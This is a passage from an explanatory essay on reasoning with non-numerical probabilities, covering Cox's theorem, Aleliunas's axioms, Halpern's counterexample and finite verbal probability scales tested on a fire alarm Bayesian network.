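| P(H) | 0.833 | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| P(H given E) | 0.833 | 0.871 | 0.793 |

All three measures put the sixteen events in the same order, but E leaves the probability of H unchanged under the first, raises it under the second and lowers it under the third. Telling the measures apart requires comparing H given E with H given nothing. The two conditions differ, so the divisor no longer cancels.

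A complete ordering is also hard to specify because it must rank every event. The fire network has only four variables, but its sixteen possible worlds give 65,536 events.

### Ordered priors and ordered likelihoods

People rarely have opinions about how likely a conjunction such as "fire, alarm and smoke" is. They more often know which hypothesis is more common and which makes the evidence more likely, and they give these as two separate orderings. A hypothesis that comes first in both orderings also comes first in the posterior. If the orderings conflict, as they did for fire and tampering after the alarm, either hypothesis can come first in the posterior.

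Suppose two exclusive hypotheses have priors 0.6 and 0.4. If the evidence has probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 under the second, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the first hypothesis remains more probable. If the second likelihood is 0.9 instead, the products are 0.30 and 0.36, and the second hypothesis becomes more probable. The priors have the same order in both cases, and so do the likelihoods. Ranking all four numbers together doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the order both times is second likelihood, first prior, first likelihood, second prior.

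Even when the posteriors are far from equal, the orderings may not determine which hypothesis is more probable. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism*, give a pair of cases with a coin of unknown bias. In one, the priors are 0.49 and 0.51 and the likelihoods of heads are 0.99 and 0.01, so the first hypothesis has a posterior of about 0.99 after heads. In the other, the priors are 0.01 and 0.99 and the likelihoods are 0.51 and 0.49, so its posterior is about 0.01. In both cases, the first hypothesis has the lower prior and the higher likelihood.

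Since these orderings can't always determine what to believe, Mayo-Wilson and Saraf ask what they can show about the evidence. They use one ordering for likelihoods, on which experimenters may agree, and another for each person's beliefs. Both contain statements of the form "A given B is more likely than C given D". One of their axioms replaces multiplication. Suppose C is part of B and B is part of A, and likewise for C′, B′ and A′. If B given A is at least as likely as B′ given A′, and C given B is at least as likely as C′ given B′, then C given A is at least as likely as C′ given A′.

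Galileo's discovery in 1610 of four objects that moved with Jupiter is an example of comparing probabilities without numbers. He had no way to measure how often four unrelated objects would appear in those positions, yet scientists reasonably agree that the observation was more likely if the objects orbited Jupiter than if they were unrelated to it.

For Mayo-Wilson and Saraf, evidence favours one hypothesis over another if, supposing that one of the two is true, it would make everyone with permissible beliefs more confident in the first. They prove that, for two specific hypotheses, this happens exactly when the evidence is more likely under the first. Galileo's comparison was therefore enough to show which hypothesis his observation favoured.

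A version of the principle that only the likelihoods of the observed data matter also holds in the qualitative setting. Suppose one trial treats 100 patients and another treats patients until two have died, and in both the second death occurs at patient 100. A standard significance test of the hypothesis that the new treatment is no better than one with a 94 per cent survival rate gives a p-value just above the usual 0.05 threshold for the first trial and well below it for the second. On Mayo-Wilson and Saraf's account, the two identical records should change beliefs in the same way, even without numerical likelihoods.

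The likelihood ordering does not always determine which of two pieces of evidence is stronger. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf imagine a ball drawn from an urn that is one of two types, each holding 200 balls. The first type has 2 red balls and 1 white. The second has 20 red and, depending on the version of the example, 9 or 11 white. Red is therefore ten times as likely with the second type as with the first, while white is nine or eleven times as likely. This makes red the stronger evidence for the second type when that type has 9 white balls, and white the stronger evidence when it has 11, even though the four likelihoods of red and white have the same order in both versions.

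Comparing other outcomes reveals the difference. Suppose the person puts the ball back and draws again. "Red, then cobalt" is half as likely as "red", since half the balls are cobalt. With the second type of urn, its probability is 10 in 200, which is higher than that of white in one version and lower in the other. The cobalt balls serve the same purpose as the caretaker's marked ones.

### Where the arithmetic returns

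Ibeling and colleagues explain why conditional comparisons are so much harder to handle than plain ones. They measure the difficulty of a language by how hard it is to decide whether any probability measure makes a given set of statements true. For bare comparisons of events, this problem is NP-complete, so a solution is easy to check but may be hard to find. Adding sums, as Delgrande and colleagues do, leaves it NP-complete. In both languages, the statements are linear inequalities. If they have a solution, they have one in which few worlds have positive probability and each probability is a fairly short fraction, so a computer can check it quickly.

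Comparisons under a single condition, such as "A given E is at least as likely as B given E", stay at the same level, because they reduce to comparisons of conjunctions. With different conditions, that reduction fails. "A given B is at least as likely as C given D" means

P(A and B) × P(D) ≥ P(C and D) × P(B),

and this contains products of unknown probabilities.

Comparisons that involve products of probabilities can force a probability to be irrational, which bare comparisons of events never can. Suppose that "A and B" is as likely as not, and that A given B is as likely as B. The first statement makes P(A and B) equal to 1/2, and the second makes it equal to P(B)², so P(B) is 1/√2, or about 0.707.

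Deciding whether a set of such conditional comparisons is consistent is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. Problems of this difficulty are called ∃ℝ-complete. They are at least as hard as every problem in NP, and most researchers expect them to be harder, but nobody has proved it.

The proof expresses arithmetic through events. When two events exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is a sum, and when they are independent, the probability of "A and B" is a product. A language that can express only that two events are equally likely and that two events are independent therefore reaches the full difficulty without using numbers. The same is true of a language that can express only that two events are equally likely and that one event raises or lowers the probability of another. Reasoning is harder when statements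 involve multiplication as well as addition, and much of what people would call qualitative reasoning about evidence involves both.

The results concern the worst case when checking arbitrary sets of statements for consistency, so an engineer with ten conditional comparisons may have no difficulty. Still, the results undercut the hope that reasoning about evidence is generally easier without numbers.

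Conditional comparisons also lack a fully proven counterpart to Scott's theorem. Zoltan Domotor proposed a set of axioms in 1969 and is generally credited with showing that they are necessary and sufficient for agreement with a probability measure. Ibeling and colleagues found that one step in his proof needs further justification. The step appears to assume that any table of numbers that reproduces the ordering of products must consist of products of probabilities, and they gave a table for two outcomes that reproduces the ordering but does not consist of such products. They proved that the axioms suffice when there are only two outcomes and left the general case open.

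## What replaces addition and division on a symbolic scale

Comparisons between events are hard to chain together. An engineer may judge that a fire is unlikely but that smoke is likely if there is one. With numbers, she could multiply the two probabilities to get the probability of fire and smoke together. She can do something similar on a scale of symbols once somebody has defined how the symbols combine. Multiplication carries over quite easily to values that aren't numbers, but addition and division, which Bayes' theorem also needs, do not.

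### Aleliunas's axioms

In 1988 Aleliunas asked which sets of values could serve as probabilities. He assigned a mark to every conditional probability, such as "fire given smoke". Only the order of the marks matters, and that order may be partial. At one extreme, every conditional probability has a different mark, as Keynes proposed. At the other, the only marks are "impossible", "maybe" and "certain".

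His axioms limit how the marks in one person's beliefs can relate to each other. In words, the main ones are:

- **Negation.** A function i turns the mark of A into the mark of "not A". It reverses the order, so the more probable A is, the less probable "not A" is.
- **Conjunction.** A function h turns the mark of "A given B" and the mark of B into the mark of "A and B". Raising either input never lowers the output, and the output is "impossible" only if one of the inputs is.
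- **Cases.** The mark of A lies between its mark given B and its mark given "not B", if those two are comparable.
- **Richness.** For unrelated propositions, any combination of marks is a permissible set of beliefs.

With ordinary probabilities, i(p) is 1 − p and h is multiplication. On other scales, i is the inverse and h is the product, written here as p · q.

The richness axioms let us prove that the product is associative and commutative. For any marks a, b and c, they allow somebody to give A the mark a, "B given A" the mark b and "C given A and B" the mark c. She can work out the mark of "A and B and C" as c · (b · a) or as (c · b) · a, and these must be equal because they are marks of the same event. A similar argument with two independent propositions shows that the product is commutative.

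Aleliunas has no axiom for adding the probabilities of exclusive events because, he says, additivity "essentially forces probabilities to be numbers". The logic of Delgrande and colleagues shows why, since comparing sums of probabilities lets people work out individual probabilities.

He gives three models that satisfy the axioms. The first has only the values 0 and 1 and amounts to ordinary logic. The second is the real interval from 0 to 1 with its usual arithmetic. The third starts from two symbols, LIKELY and UNLIKELY, where UNLIKELY is the inverse of LIKELY and lies below it. Multiplying and inverting these symbols creates new ones, and he adds another symbol wherever a division has no answer.

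The third model ranks two marks only if their order follows from the rules. LIKELY · LIKELY can't rank above LIKELY, but the model doesn't rank it against UNLIKELY. If LIKELY stood for 0.9, LIKELY · LIKELY would be 0.81 and UNLIKELY 0.1, but if LIKELY stood for 0.6, they would be 0.36 and 0.4. Aleliunas claims only that his axioms allow a good approximation to how English works. The model never has to round a result, but a doctor who asks how probable a diagnosis is may get a long string of LIKELYs and inverses.

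### Division as a search for solutions

The probability of A given B is P(A and B) divided by P(B). On a symbolic scale, division is replaced by solving an equation. If "A and B" has the value p and B has the value q, the conditional probability is any r for which r · q = p. Xiang and colleagues call r the solution. One of the richness axioms guarantees that a solution exists whenever p is no greater than q. With real numbers the solution is also unique unless q is 0, but on a coarser scale several values may fit.

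On a scale of "certain", "likely", "unlikely" and "impossible", the product of "unlikely" and any grade except "impossible" has to be "unlikely", because a product never exceeds its factors and is never "impossible" unless one of them is. So if "smoke" and "fire and smoke" are both "unlikely", the probability of fire given smoke could be "unlikely", "likely" or "certain". Xiang and colleagues let division return a range of grades and use that range in later calculations.

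The order of operations also matters. Multiplying "likely" by "unlikely" and then dividing by "unlikely" gives anything from "unlikely" to "certain". Dividing "unlikely" by "unlikely" first and then multiplying by "likely" gives "likely" at most. A program therefore can't cancel or rearrange factors as it would with numbers. These ranges of possible results cause serious problems on short verbal scales.

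### Adding up cases without addition

Reasoning by cases needs the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). Xiang and colleagues get it from the operations they have, by calculating the probability that neither case happens:

f1 = i(p(A | not B) · i(p(B)))

f2 = i(p(A | B) · p(B) / f1)

p(A) = i(f1 · f2)

Here f1 is the probability that "A and not B" is false, and f2 is the probability that "A and B" is false given that "A and not B" is false. The product f1 · f2 is the probability that both are false, which is the probability of "not A", and its inverse is the probability of A.

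The formula is exact for real numbers. Write x for P(A and B) and y for P(A and not B). Then f1 = 1 − y and f2 = 1 − x/(1 − y), so f1 × f2 = 1 − y − x, and the last step gives x + y. For smoke in the fire network, y is 0.0099 and x is 0.009, so f1 is 0.9901 and f2 is about 0.9909. Their product is 0.9811, and the probability of smoke is 0.0189, as before.

The alarm has four cases instead of two, and each extra case adds another division. Xiang and colleagues count 19 products, 9 solutions (divisions) and 14 inverses in the calculation of P(fire | smoke and alarm). On a coarse scale, any of the nine divisions can give a range of values instead of a single value.

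Sometimes a range is the only correct answer. *Lowbrow Bayesian Updates* (Lynch, 2024) describes the simplest updating as crossing possibilities off a list. Someone wakes from a long sleep in daylight, so it is morning, around noon or teatime. People nearby are eating tea cookies, which, Lynch supposes, nobody does around noon. That leaves morning or teatime.

On the three-mark scale, "morning" and "teatime" are each "maybe" before and after the person sees the cookies. But "morning or teatime" is "maybe" before and "certain" after, so no rule that adds two "maybes" to get a single mark can be right both times. The three-step formula gives the range from "maybe" to "certain", which is the narrowest answer that the two marks allow.

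### When the scale has to be numerical

Aleliunas also asked when the axioms leave no alternative to ordinary probabilities. The answer depends on what happens when a value is repeatedly multiplied by itself. With real numbers, any value between 0 and 1 eventually falls below any given positive value. For example, 44 independent claims that each have probability 0.9 have a joint probability of less than 0.01. A scale with this property is called archimedean.

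He proved that, given the axioms, a scale is both totally ordered and archimedean if and only if it is a copy of part of the real interval from 0 to 1, with ordinary multiplication and with 1 − p as the inverse. He called this the Tar-Pit theorem, joking about how readily people sink into old ideas.

Anyone who accepts the axioms but wants to avoid numbers must therefore give up either total order or the archimedean property. The LIKELY and UNLIKELY model lacks total order. Every finite scale with at least one grade between "impossible" and "certain" lacks the archimedean property, because repeatedly multiplying its lowest grade above "impossible" by itself never changes it.

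Giving up the archimedean property can cause errors in long arguments. On a scale where "likely" times "likely" is "likely", a conjunction of 44 independent likely claims is still likely. This is harmless if "likely" means very close to certain, but badly wrong if it means 0.9, because the conjunction then has a probability of about 0.01.

### Cox's theorem and finite domains

The physicist Richard Cox addressed the same question in 1946 and concluded that any reasonable system of belief must be equivalent to probability. *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 1999) lists Cox's assumptions. Degrees of belief are real numbers, the belief in "not A" is a function S of the belief in A, and the belief in "A and B" is a function F of the belief in B given A and the belief in A. Cox argued that if S and F are smooth enough, some rescaling turns the beliefs into probabilities.

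The rescaling is needed because degrees of belief can satisfy Cox's assumptions without being probabilities. For example, someone who always reports the square of her probability satisfies them, with F(x, y) = xy and S(x) = (1 − √x)². Taking square roots recovers the probabilities.

The result has been very influential. Peter Cheeseman, a researcher in artificial intelligence, called it the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory", and the physicist E. T. Jaynes made it central to his book on probability. It also appears to rule out most non-numerical schemes, since their users would be working with probabilities whether they knew it or not.

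The weak point in Cox's proof is its argument that F is associative. The proof calculates the belief in three nested events in two ways, as in the argument from Aleliunas's richness axiom. This shows associativity only for triples of belief values that occur together along a chain of nested events, and finitely many events give only finitely many such triples.

Halpern built an example with twelve outcomes in four groups of three. The weights in different groups differ by enormous factors, so that the groups barely interfere with each other. In each group, F combines the belief in the first outcome given the first two with the belief in the first two given the whole group, and returns the belief in the first outcome given the group:

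| Group | Relative weights | What the group fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

With ordinary probabilities δ would be 0. Halpern makes it slightly positive by moving a tiny amount of weight between two outcomes in group 4 whenever the evidence leaves all three outcomes of that group open. Groups 1 and 3 give F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = 3/19, while groups 2 and 4 give F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = (3 − δ)/19, so F is not associative. Multiplication and every rescaled version of it are associative, so no rescaling can turn these beliefs into probabilities. Yet F is infinitely differentiable and increasing, S(x) is 1 − x, and the belief that one of several exclusive events occurs is the sum of the beliefs in each.

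The same example refutes a theorem of T. L. Fine about comparisons of conditional probabilities. Domotor's proof about such comparisons also has a gap. Like the five-outcome ordering of Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, the example is close to a probability measure. Its beliefs never reverse a strict comparison and differ from real probabilities by at most δ. Halpern conjectures that every function satisfying Cox's assumptions is close to a probability in some such sense. He doesn't conclude that we should abandon probability, which has other justifications.

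### Repairs to Cox's theorem

Snow, who also wrote about de Finetti's axioms, replied in 1998 to an earlier version of Halpern's paper. He pointed out that Cox had in fact assumed associativity outright in 1946. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, conceded the point but thought that it made the theorem less convincing. Cox himself had shown that an associative function with continuous second derivatives must be multiplication on some rescaling, so the assumption already contains much of the conclusion. The proof also needs S to satisfy

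y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x))

for all values, including values that nobody's beliefs ever take. The formula S(x) = 1 − x satisfies this equation, but it would be odd to propose it as an obvious truth about belief.

Other repairs add events. Jeff Paris assumed in 1994 that, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of nested events has conditional beliefs arbitrarily close to them. This makes the proof rigorous but requires infinitely many events. An engineer can supply them by adding imaginary coin tosses to her problem, much as de Finetti did, though he later regretted it. Alternatively, she can require the same F and S to work for every possible problem, not just hers.

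Aleliunas's richness axioms are of this last kind, since they let any three marks occur together in somebody's beliefs. The Tar-Pit theorem seems to hold under these axioms, although Halpern lists it among the results that his counterexample defeats. The axioms force the product to be associative for all marks, and no associative product fits his example.

Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, look for the weakest assumption that would suffice. They propose refinability, which allows anyone to split off a new subcase of an event and give it a degree of plausibility already used elsewhere in the problem. In Halpern's example, this would allow a chain of nested events with the values 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, which gives two different answers for the same conjunction. Arnborg and Sjödin think a system that breaks down this easily is defective. Refinability is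 a reasonable requirement for a program that has to accept new variables, but less obviously so for someone with twelve outcomes and no plans to add any.

Van Horn, in *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, instead starts from requirements on how plausibility should respect propositional logic. Defining new symbols or adding irrelevant information must not change existing plausibilities. If A implies B but B doesn't imply A, then A must be strictly less plausible than B. These assumptions lead to the classical definition of probability, the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones.

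None of these repairs allows a fixed list of grades. On Van Horn's assumptions, each additional head in a run of coin tosses makes the run strictly less plausible, so any finite list runs out. Arnborg and Sjödin reach the same result by requiring the product to increase strictly with each factor, which puts "likely" times "likely" below "likely", and each further product lower still. Aleliunas requires only that raising a factor never lowers the product, which permits the ties that finite scales depend on.

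The main disagreement is therefore over whether a conjunction must always be strictly less probable than its parts. This is hard to deny as a claim about the world, unless one part guarantees the other, but it is too strong as a rule for how people report probabilities. A doctor who calls a symptom "unlikely" and also calls that symptom together with another "unlikely" does not contradict herself, because she is rounding.

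*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies Cox's theorem to legal proof, which some theorists describe as comparing the plausibility of rival explanations. The paper uses the theorem to conclude that such comparisons can take the form of posterior odds "under minimal rational constraints". But a trial involves only a few explanations and a limited body of evidence, so it is a finite problem of the kind Halpern considered. The conclusion therefore needs refinability or a similar assumption, which goes beyond minimal constraints.

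### Scales with their own "plus" and "times"

Aleliunas keeps a rule for negation and does without a rule for addition. Adnan Darwiche and Matthew Ginsberg in 1992, and later Halpern, in *Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks*, did the reverse. In Halpern's version, the values form a partial order with a top and a bottom, and two operations combine them:

- "Plus" gives the value of "A or B" from the values of A and B when they exclude each other.
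- "Times" gives the value of "A and B" from the values of "A given B" and B.

"Times" must distribute over "plus", as multiplication does over addition. It must also allow cancelling: if a times c is no greater than b times c, and c isn't the bottom value, then a is no greater than b. Halpern calls a system with these properties an algebraic conditional plausibility measure. Several familiar schemes qualify:

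| Values | "Plus" | "Times" |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Addition | Multiplication |
| "Possible" and "impossible" | Possible if either is | Possible if both are |
| Ranks | The smaller | Addition |
| Possibility measures | The larger | Multiplication, or the smaller |
| Sets of probability measures | Addition, measure by measure | Multiplication, measure by measure |

Lynch's example shows what changes when "plus" replaces negation. If the person records only whether each event is possible, then "morning or teatime" is possible exactly when at least one of its parts is, so its value is never a range. But knowing whether an event is possible no longer determines whether its negation is. "Morning or teatime" is possible both before and after the cookies appear, while its negation is possible before and impossible after. To find out whether an event is certain, the person has to check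 separately whether its negation is possible.

The conditions on "plus" and "times" apply only to combinations of values that can actually occur. This matters for possibility measures that use the minimum as "times". Since min(0.7, 0.3) = min(0.5, 0.3), cancellation would fail if all combinations counted. But when a division has several solutions, possibility theory takes the largest, which is 1, as the conditional value. An event therefore never has value 0.7 or 0.5 given a condition with value 0.3.

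Some natural schemes have no operation that works as addition. Suppose two advisers give the next call-out these probabilities: fire 0.1 and 0.3, leak 0.3 and 0.1, break-in 0.1 and 0.3. A cautious caretaker keeps only the lower figure for each event, which is 0.1 for all three. But the lower figure for "fire or leak" is 0.4, while for "fire or break-in" it is 0.2, and no rule for combining 0.1 with 0.1 can give both. The scheme in the last row of the table avoids this by keeping both advisers' figures and doing the arithmetic separately for each. One event then counts as more plausible than another only when the advisers agree, so some pairs remain unranked, as Keynes wanted.

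Arnborg and Sjödin argue that this case is quite general. If a partially ordered system is refinable and has a "plus" and a "times" that obey the usual algebraic laws, its values are equivalent to lists of probabilities, one for each of a set of distributions, though some of these probabilities may be infinitely small.

### When a Bayesian network still works

Halpern finds conditions under which both parts of a Bayesian network, the arrows and the tables, survive the loss of numbers.

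With ordinary probabilities, if learning A doesn't change the probability of B, then learning B doesn't change the probability of A. Other scales don't guarantee this, so Halpern's definition of independence requires both conditions. He proves that independence defined this way obeys the usual four rules for every algebraic measure, so people can read it off the diagram as they would with numerical probabilities. In the fire network, learning about smoke still doesn't change how likely tampering is until someone learns about the alarm.

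In each row of the tables, the values for "true" and "false" must also combine by "plus" to the top value, as 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1. "Plus" and "times" must be associative and commutative, and a few other conditions ensure that the necessary divisions exist. The tables then determine exactly one measure over all the worlds. Each of the sixteen worlds in the fire network gets the product of its four table entries, and a proposition gets the values of the worlds in which it holds, combined by "plus". Standard algorithms for large networks also work, because they use only these properties.

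If "plus" takes the larger value, the rule for rows requires at least one entry in each row to have the top grade. An expert who would put both smoke and no smoke in the middle of the scale, given some condition, must still give at least one of them the top grade.

Sets of probability measures satisfy all the conditions but can give strange results about independence. If a coin has either two heads or two tails, one toss reveals the next. Yet the tosses satisfy the multiplication rule for independence under each hypothesis, so a definition based on that rule would call them independent. Halpern's definition avoids this mistake. But if the coin instead lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.01, his definition also calls the tosses independent, even though one head is strong evidence that the next toss will land heads. The set doesn't include probabilities for the two hypotheses, so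 the first toss can't shift belief between them.

### Values outside the real numbers

Instead of using a short list of grades, a scale can give up the archimedean property by adding infinitesimals, which are positive values smaller than every positive real number. If ε is infinitesimal, the conjunction of any finite number of independent claims, each with probability 1 − ε, still has a probability above 0.99. Each extra claim lowers the probability by only an infinitesimal amount. Addition and division work as usual, so they give single values rather than ranges.

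In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) start from preferences between bets and drop the archimedean condition. Their coherence test, like Scott's cancellation condition, compares the total payoffs of two lists of bets. They prove that a person with coherent preferences can always extend them coherently to any larger set of bets. If the preferences are complete and cover all sums and multiples of the bets, they can be represented by values in some ordered number system that contains the real numbers.

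The extra values are useful for people who always prefer one bet to another if it never pays less and sometimes pays more. Suppose someone picks a point at random on a line. Real-valued probabilities must give almost every point a probability of 0, so a ticket that pays only if a particular one of those points is picked is worth nothing. With an infinitesimal probability, the ticket is worth slightly more than nothing.

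*Axioms for the Measure of Evidence (2025)* also goes beyond the real numbers, using a measure of evidence that can be infinite or infinitesimal. It addresses the conflict between treating all possibilities equally and having infinitely many of them. In a fair draw from all the whole numbers, for example, no real number can be the probability of each one, because the probabilities would add up to either 0 or infinity.

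According to Arnborg and Sjödin, every finite model that uses infinitesimals is equivalent to one with ordinary probabilities, so finite problems don't strictly need them. They still consider infinitesimals a useful simplification, especially early in an assessment, when people think in orders of magnitude.

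## Scales with a fixed number of verbal grades

Aleliunas's axioms allow many scales, but a program that reasons in a doctor's own words can use very few of them. Xiang and colleagues wanted their EEG program to use a short list of comparable grades, reach conclusions that looked reasonable to a human expert, and keep the independence assumptions of a Bayesian network. They worked out every finite, totally ordered scale that satisfies the axioms and checked whether any of them gave reasonable conclusions.

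### How the idempotent grades determine the rest

The grades are numbered from 1 for "certain" to n for "impossible", so larger numbers mean less probable. The inverse, which takes the grade of a proposition to the grade of its negation, must reverse this order. A finite list can be reversed in only one way, with grade 1 swapping with grade n, grade 2 with grade n − 1, and so on, so the product is the only operation left to choose. On an eight-grade scale, for example, if fire has grade 6, no fire must have grade 3.

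A grade is idempotent if its product with itself is the same grade. "Certain" and "impossible" are always idempotent. So is the lowest grade above "impossible", because its product with itself can't be more probable than it is and, under the axioms, can't be "impossible".

The product of an idempotent grade p and any other grade q is the less probable of the two. If q is less probable than p, the axioms guarantee some r for which q = p · r, so p · q = p · p · r = p · r = q. If q is more probable than p, then p · q is at least as probable as p · p, which is p, and it can't be more probable than p, so p · q = p.

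When two grades lie between the same neighbouring idempotent grades, multiplying them adds their distances below the upper idempotent grade, and the product cannot fall below the lower one. Suppose grades 1, 4, 7 and 8 of an eight-grade scale are idempotent. Grade 5 is one step below grade 4, so grade 5 times itself is two steps below, which is grade 6. Grade 6 times itself would be four steps below grade 4, but the product stops at grade 7, the next idempotent grade. If an idempotent grade lies between two grades, their product is again the less probable one.

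The choice of idempotent grades determines every entry in the product table. Three grades must be idempotent, and each of the other n − 3 may or may not be. That gives 2^(n−3) legal algebras, which is 2 for four grades, 4 for five and 32 for eight.

In the early 1990s Gaspar Mayor and Joan Torrens found the same structure in fuzzy logic, the study of statements that can be partly true. Esteva, García-Cerdaña and Godo summarise their results in *Smooth Finite T-norms and Their Equational Axiomatization*. Every such table is made of stretches where the product counts steps and stretches where it is the less probable grade. No stretch with intermediate grades behaves like ordinary multiplication.

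### Certain, likely, unlikely, impossible

Four grades are enough to show what this costs. "Unlikely" has to be idempotent, so the only choice is whether "likely" is. The two possible algebras differ in three places:

| Calculation | "Likely" not idempotent | "Likely" idempotent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely × likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Likely ÷ likely | Certain | Likely or certain |
| Unlikely ÷ likely | Unlikely or likely | Unlikely |
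| Unlikely ÷ unlikely | Anything but impossible | Anything but impossible |

Suppose "likely" stands for 0.9. Two independent claims of that strength are both true with probability 0.81, which most people would still call likely. Seven such claims are all true with probability 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, which is slightly less likely than not.

The first algebra makes the conjunction unlikely after two claims instead of seven, and the second keeps it likely however many claims there are. A scale with only one grade between "certain" and "unlikely" can't record how many claims have been combined, so the conjunction must become unlikely at the second claim or never. The first algebra would suit an expert for whom "likely" means about 0.7, since 0.7 squared is 0.49, but then "unlikely" has to mean about 0.3, which is far too high for the chance of a fire tonight.

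### Two faults in division

On larger scales, Xiang and colleagues found two recurring problems, both in division. The table gives some results for three of the 32 eight-grade algebras, where "7 to 2" means any grade from 7 up to 2.

| Division | Idempotent: 1, 7, 8 | Idempotent: 1, 4, 7, 8 | Idempotent: all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 6 ÷ grade 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grade 6 ÷ grade 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Grade 6 ÷ grade 6 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
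| Grade 7 ÷ grade 6 | 7 to 2 | 7 to 5 | 7 |
| Grade 7 ÷ grade 7 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

They call the first problem denominator-indifference. In the last column, dividing grade 6 by either grade 2 or grade 5 gives grade 6, so the divisor makes no difference. In Bayes' theorem, the divisor is the probability of the evidence. If "fire and smoke" has probability 0.01, the posterior for fire is about 0.011 when smoke has probability 0.9, but 0.5 when smoke has probability 0.02. An algebra with this fault gives surprising evidence no more weight than expected evidence.

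The second problem is ambiguity-generation, in which a division returns a range of grades. If every grade is idempotent, dividing any grade by itself gives everything from that grade up to "certain". If only grades 1, 7 and 8 are idempotent, only dividing grade 7 produces ranges. But calculations reach grade 7 easily, because products of moderate grades quickly fall to it and because it is the inverse of grade 2, which an expert will use for anything nearly certain. Later steps take the range as input and usually widen it.

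### Why a different algebra or more grades don't help

The team measured both problems. For denominator-indifference, they counted the divisions that leave a grade unchanged, excluding division by "certain", which should always do so. For ambiguity, they first counted the surplus grades in all the ranges of the division table. The total is (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 for every legal algebra with n grades, so choosing a different algebra can't reduce it. With eight grades, there are 21 surplus grades spread over 35 divisions.

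Algebras of the same size differ in how often a calculation runs into the ranges. To estimate this, the team counted the pairs of grades whose product is less probable than both, and called the count mobility, because such products push values down the scale. The two counts always have the same sum:

denominator-indifference + mobility = (n − 2)(n − 3)/2.

With eight grades, the number of indifferent divisions and the mobility add up to 15. The algebra in which only grades 1, 7 and 8 are idempotent has 0 indifferent divisions and a mobility of 15. If grade 4 is also idempotent, there are 9 indifferent divisions and the mobility is 6. If every grade is idempotent, there are 15 indifferent divisions and the mobility is 0. Because the total is fixed, any change that makes the divisor matter more often also makes the product move more often towards grade 7.

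Mobility is a rather indirect measure of trouble, though. The product of two numerical probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 is always lower than either, so a good substitute for multiplication should also have high mobility. High mobility does harm here only because a finite scale runs out of grades at the bottom.

Xiang and colleagues point out that the average surplus per division is (n − 2)/(n + 2), which grows with n and approaches 1. But this surplus is counted in grades, and one grade is a small part of a 100-grade scale. As a share of the scale, the average range shrinks as the scale gets finer.

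A better reason for doubting large scales comes from the inverse. Suppose a scale has fifteen grades, of which only 1, 14 and 15 are idempotent, and grade 2 stands for 0.9. Seven independent claims of grade 2 have a joint grade of 8, which is the middle of the scale and its own inverse. That is about right, since their true joint probability is 0.48. Heads on a fair coin also has grade 8, but two heads in a row have grade 14, the last one before "impossible", and so do ten heads in a row. The true probabilities are 0.25 and about 0.001.

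The same thing happens with 101 grades or 1,001. Two even chances combine to give the last grade before "impossible" whenever that is the only idempotent grade between the two ends. If the middle grade is idempotent instead, ten heads in a row get the same grade as one. Other choices move the error elsewhere on the scale, because each part of the table combines grades either by counting steps or by taking the less probable grade.

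### The fire alarm network in 32 algebras

The team programmed all 32 eight-grade algebras and ran the fire alarm network in each, replacing the eight probabilities with grades:

| Entry | Probability | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.01 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0.02 | 6 |
| Smoke, given fire | 0.9 | 2 |
| Smoke, given no fire | 0.01 | 6 |
| Alarm, given fire and tampering | 0.5 | 4 |
| Alarm, given fire only | 0.99 | 2 |
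| Alarm, given tampering only | 0.85 | 2 |
| Alarm, given neither | 0.0001 | 7 |

In eight of the algebras, fire had grade 6 before any evidence and stayed there after smoke, after the alarm and after both. Another 16 gave fire the same range of grades in all three situations. These 24 algebras failed the minimum test because both clues together raised the belief in fire no further than either clue alone. The remaining eight gave fire a range covering at least half the scale when both clues were present.

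The calculation for smoke shows how the evidence gets lost. In the algebra where grades 1, 5, 7 and 8 are idempotent, "smoke and no fire" is grade 6 times grade 3, which is grade 6, and its inverse is grade 3. "Smoke and fire" is grade 2 times grade 6, which is also grade 6. Dividing that by grade 3 gives grade 6, whose inverse is grade 3. Multiplying the two inverses gives grade 5, whose inverse, grade 4, is the probability of smoke.

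Two cases with probabilities of about 0.01 each have therefore added up to the grade that stands for 0.5 elsewhere in the network. The posterior for fire is grade 6 divided by grade 4, which is grade 6, because a divisor more probable than grade 5 doesn't change a dividend less probable than grade 5. The correct probability of smoke, about 0.02, has grade 6 in this network, and dividing by that instead would give a posterior anywhere from grade 5 to "certain".

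The algebra with idempotent grades 1, 4, 7 and 8 is one of the eight that gave wide ranges, but it does better than the summary suggests. The probability of fire starts at grade 6 and rises to grade 5 after smoke alone or the alarm alone. After both, it lies between grade 4 and "certain". Every grade in that range is more probable than grade 5, so the algebra passes the minimum test. The range also includes the correct answer of 0.98, but it is too wide to tell a caretaker deciding whether to evacuate if fire is an even chance or a certainty.

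With the same formulas, tampering rises from grade 6 to grade 5 when the alarm sounds. This ties it with fire, although the numerical network makes tampering much more likely than fire (0.63 against 0.37). When smoke appears as well, tampering stays at grade 5, whereas in the numerical network its probability falls back to 0.03. The algebra then correctly ranks fire above tampering, but it does not reproduce the explaining away.

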